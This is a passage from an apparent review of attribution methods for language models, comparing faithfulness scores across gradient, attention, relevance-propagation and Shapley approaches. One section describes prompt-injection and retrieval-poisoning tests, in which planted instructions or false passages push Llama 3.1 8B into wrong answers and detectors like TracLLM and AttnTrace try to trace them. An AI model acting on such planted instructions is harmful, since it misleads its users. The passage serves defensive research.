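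$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\right)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of token $i$'s value vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that channel of the attention output at the last position, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the token's key matches the query there. The gradient comes from a single position, so the method doesn't average gradients over positions as Grad-CAM does.

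Two of the tests appear below, and higher scores are better in both. The deletion test removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes. The soft test is the corrected version of comprehensiveness, with scores averaged over three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. BoolQ is a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage.

| Method | Deletion, film reviews, 8B | Deletion, BoolQ, 8B | Soft test, 8B | Soft test, 70B | Seconds per film review, 8B |
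|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.768 | 0.416 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.370 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.878 | 0.372 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.864 | 0.366 | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.766 | 0.378 | 45.20 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.267 | 0.919 | 0.420 | 0.32 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.779 | 0.377 | not reported |

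Attention did much better than the gradient methods on film reviews, but on BoolQ the gradient methods did better and attention barely beat random scores. Mistral 7B showed the same reversal between the two datasets. The results also depended on model size. In the soft test, DeepLIFT beat random scores on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and attention did not, while on the 70-billion-parameter model attention beat random scores and DeepLIFT did not.

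Grad-ELLM's lead on the smaller Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores reach 2.4. No score on the other four datasets exceeds 0.82, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention both average 0.57, and Grad-ELLM and DeepLIFT both average 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model based on the same measures they report, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

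Zeroing a word changes both the attention weights and the content that attention carries. When Huang and Chan repeated the soft test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, Value Zeroing ranked first on the smaller Llama and Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine methods. In the sufficiency version of this test, no method was clearly best.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its method with attention, rollout and several gradient methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were recalling facts, answering questions about a passage and classifying film reviews. Its method had the best faithfulness scores on all three, and every competitor did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

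Relevance propagation has performed well compared with plain gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model failed on a realistic benchmark.

The test altered the highest-ranked tokens until the failure disappeared. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with gradients. AttnLRP and CP-LRP led to a fix in every case, and gradients led to one in 96.7% of cases. The difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is too small to favour either.

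### Shapley values against attention

The most direct comparison of Shapley values with attention uses planted passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) set up the test, and *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) added attention methods to it. In one task, an attacker inserts five copies of an instruction telling Llama 3.1 8B to give a wrong answer into a text of about 11,000 words. In the other, the attacker adds five passages with false information to a database, and the model answers from 50 retrieved passages. Each attribution method picks out five passages as most responsible for the wrong answer, and precision is the share of these that the attacker planted.

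| Method | Precision, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Precision, planted false information (NQ) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
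| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

AT2 and average attention swap ranks between the two attacks on all six datasets tested. A likely reason is that AT2 uses the same head coefficients for both tasks.

The Shapley figures come from very rough estimates. To keep the computing time close to TracLLM's, the researchers sampled only five orders for planted instructions and ten for false information. The table therefore doesn't show how well exact Shapley values would do.

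TracLLM scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until single passages remain. It averages only the largest changes in probability, for example the top 20%, so its scores are no longer Shapley values. AttnTrace averages the attention to the five most-attended tokens in each passage and repeats this on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages. Each selection has fewer planted passages, so the model's attention is less divided among them.

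The design of the attack also affects the ranking. Leave-one-out does badly because the planted passages are redundant. Testing each passage on its own does well because one planted passage is usually enough, but it would do worse if the model had to combine two passages. It takes about a hundredth of TracLLM's time.

High precision here doesn't prove that a method describes the model's calculation. The researchers also used AttnTrace on answers from GPT-5. Its attention weights are not public, so they ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same text and used Llama's weights, which played no part in GPT-5's calculation. With three planted instructions, precision was 0.68 for GPT-5's answers and 0.69 for Llama's own. Removing the passages AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.
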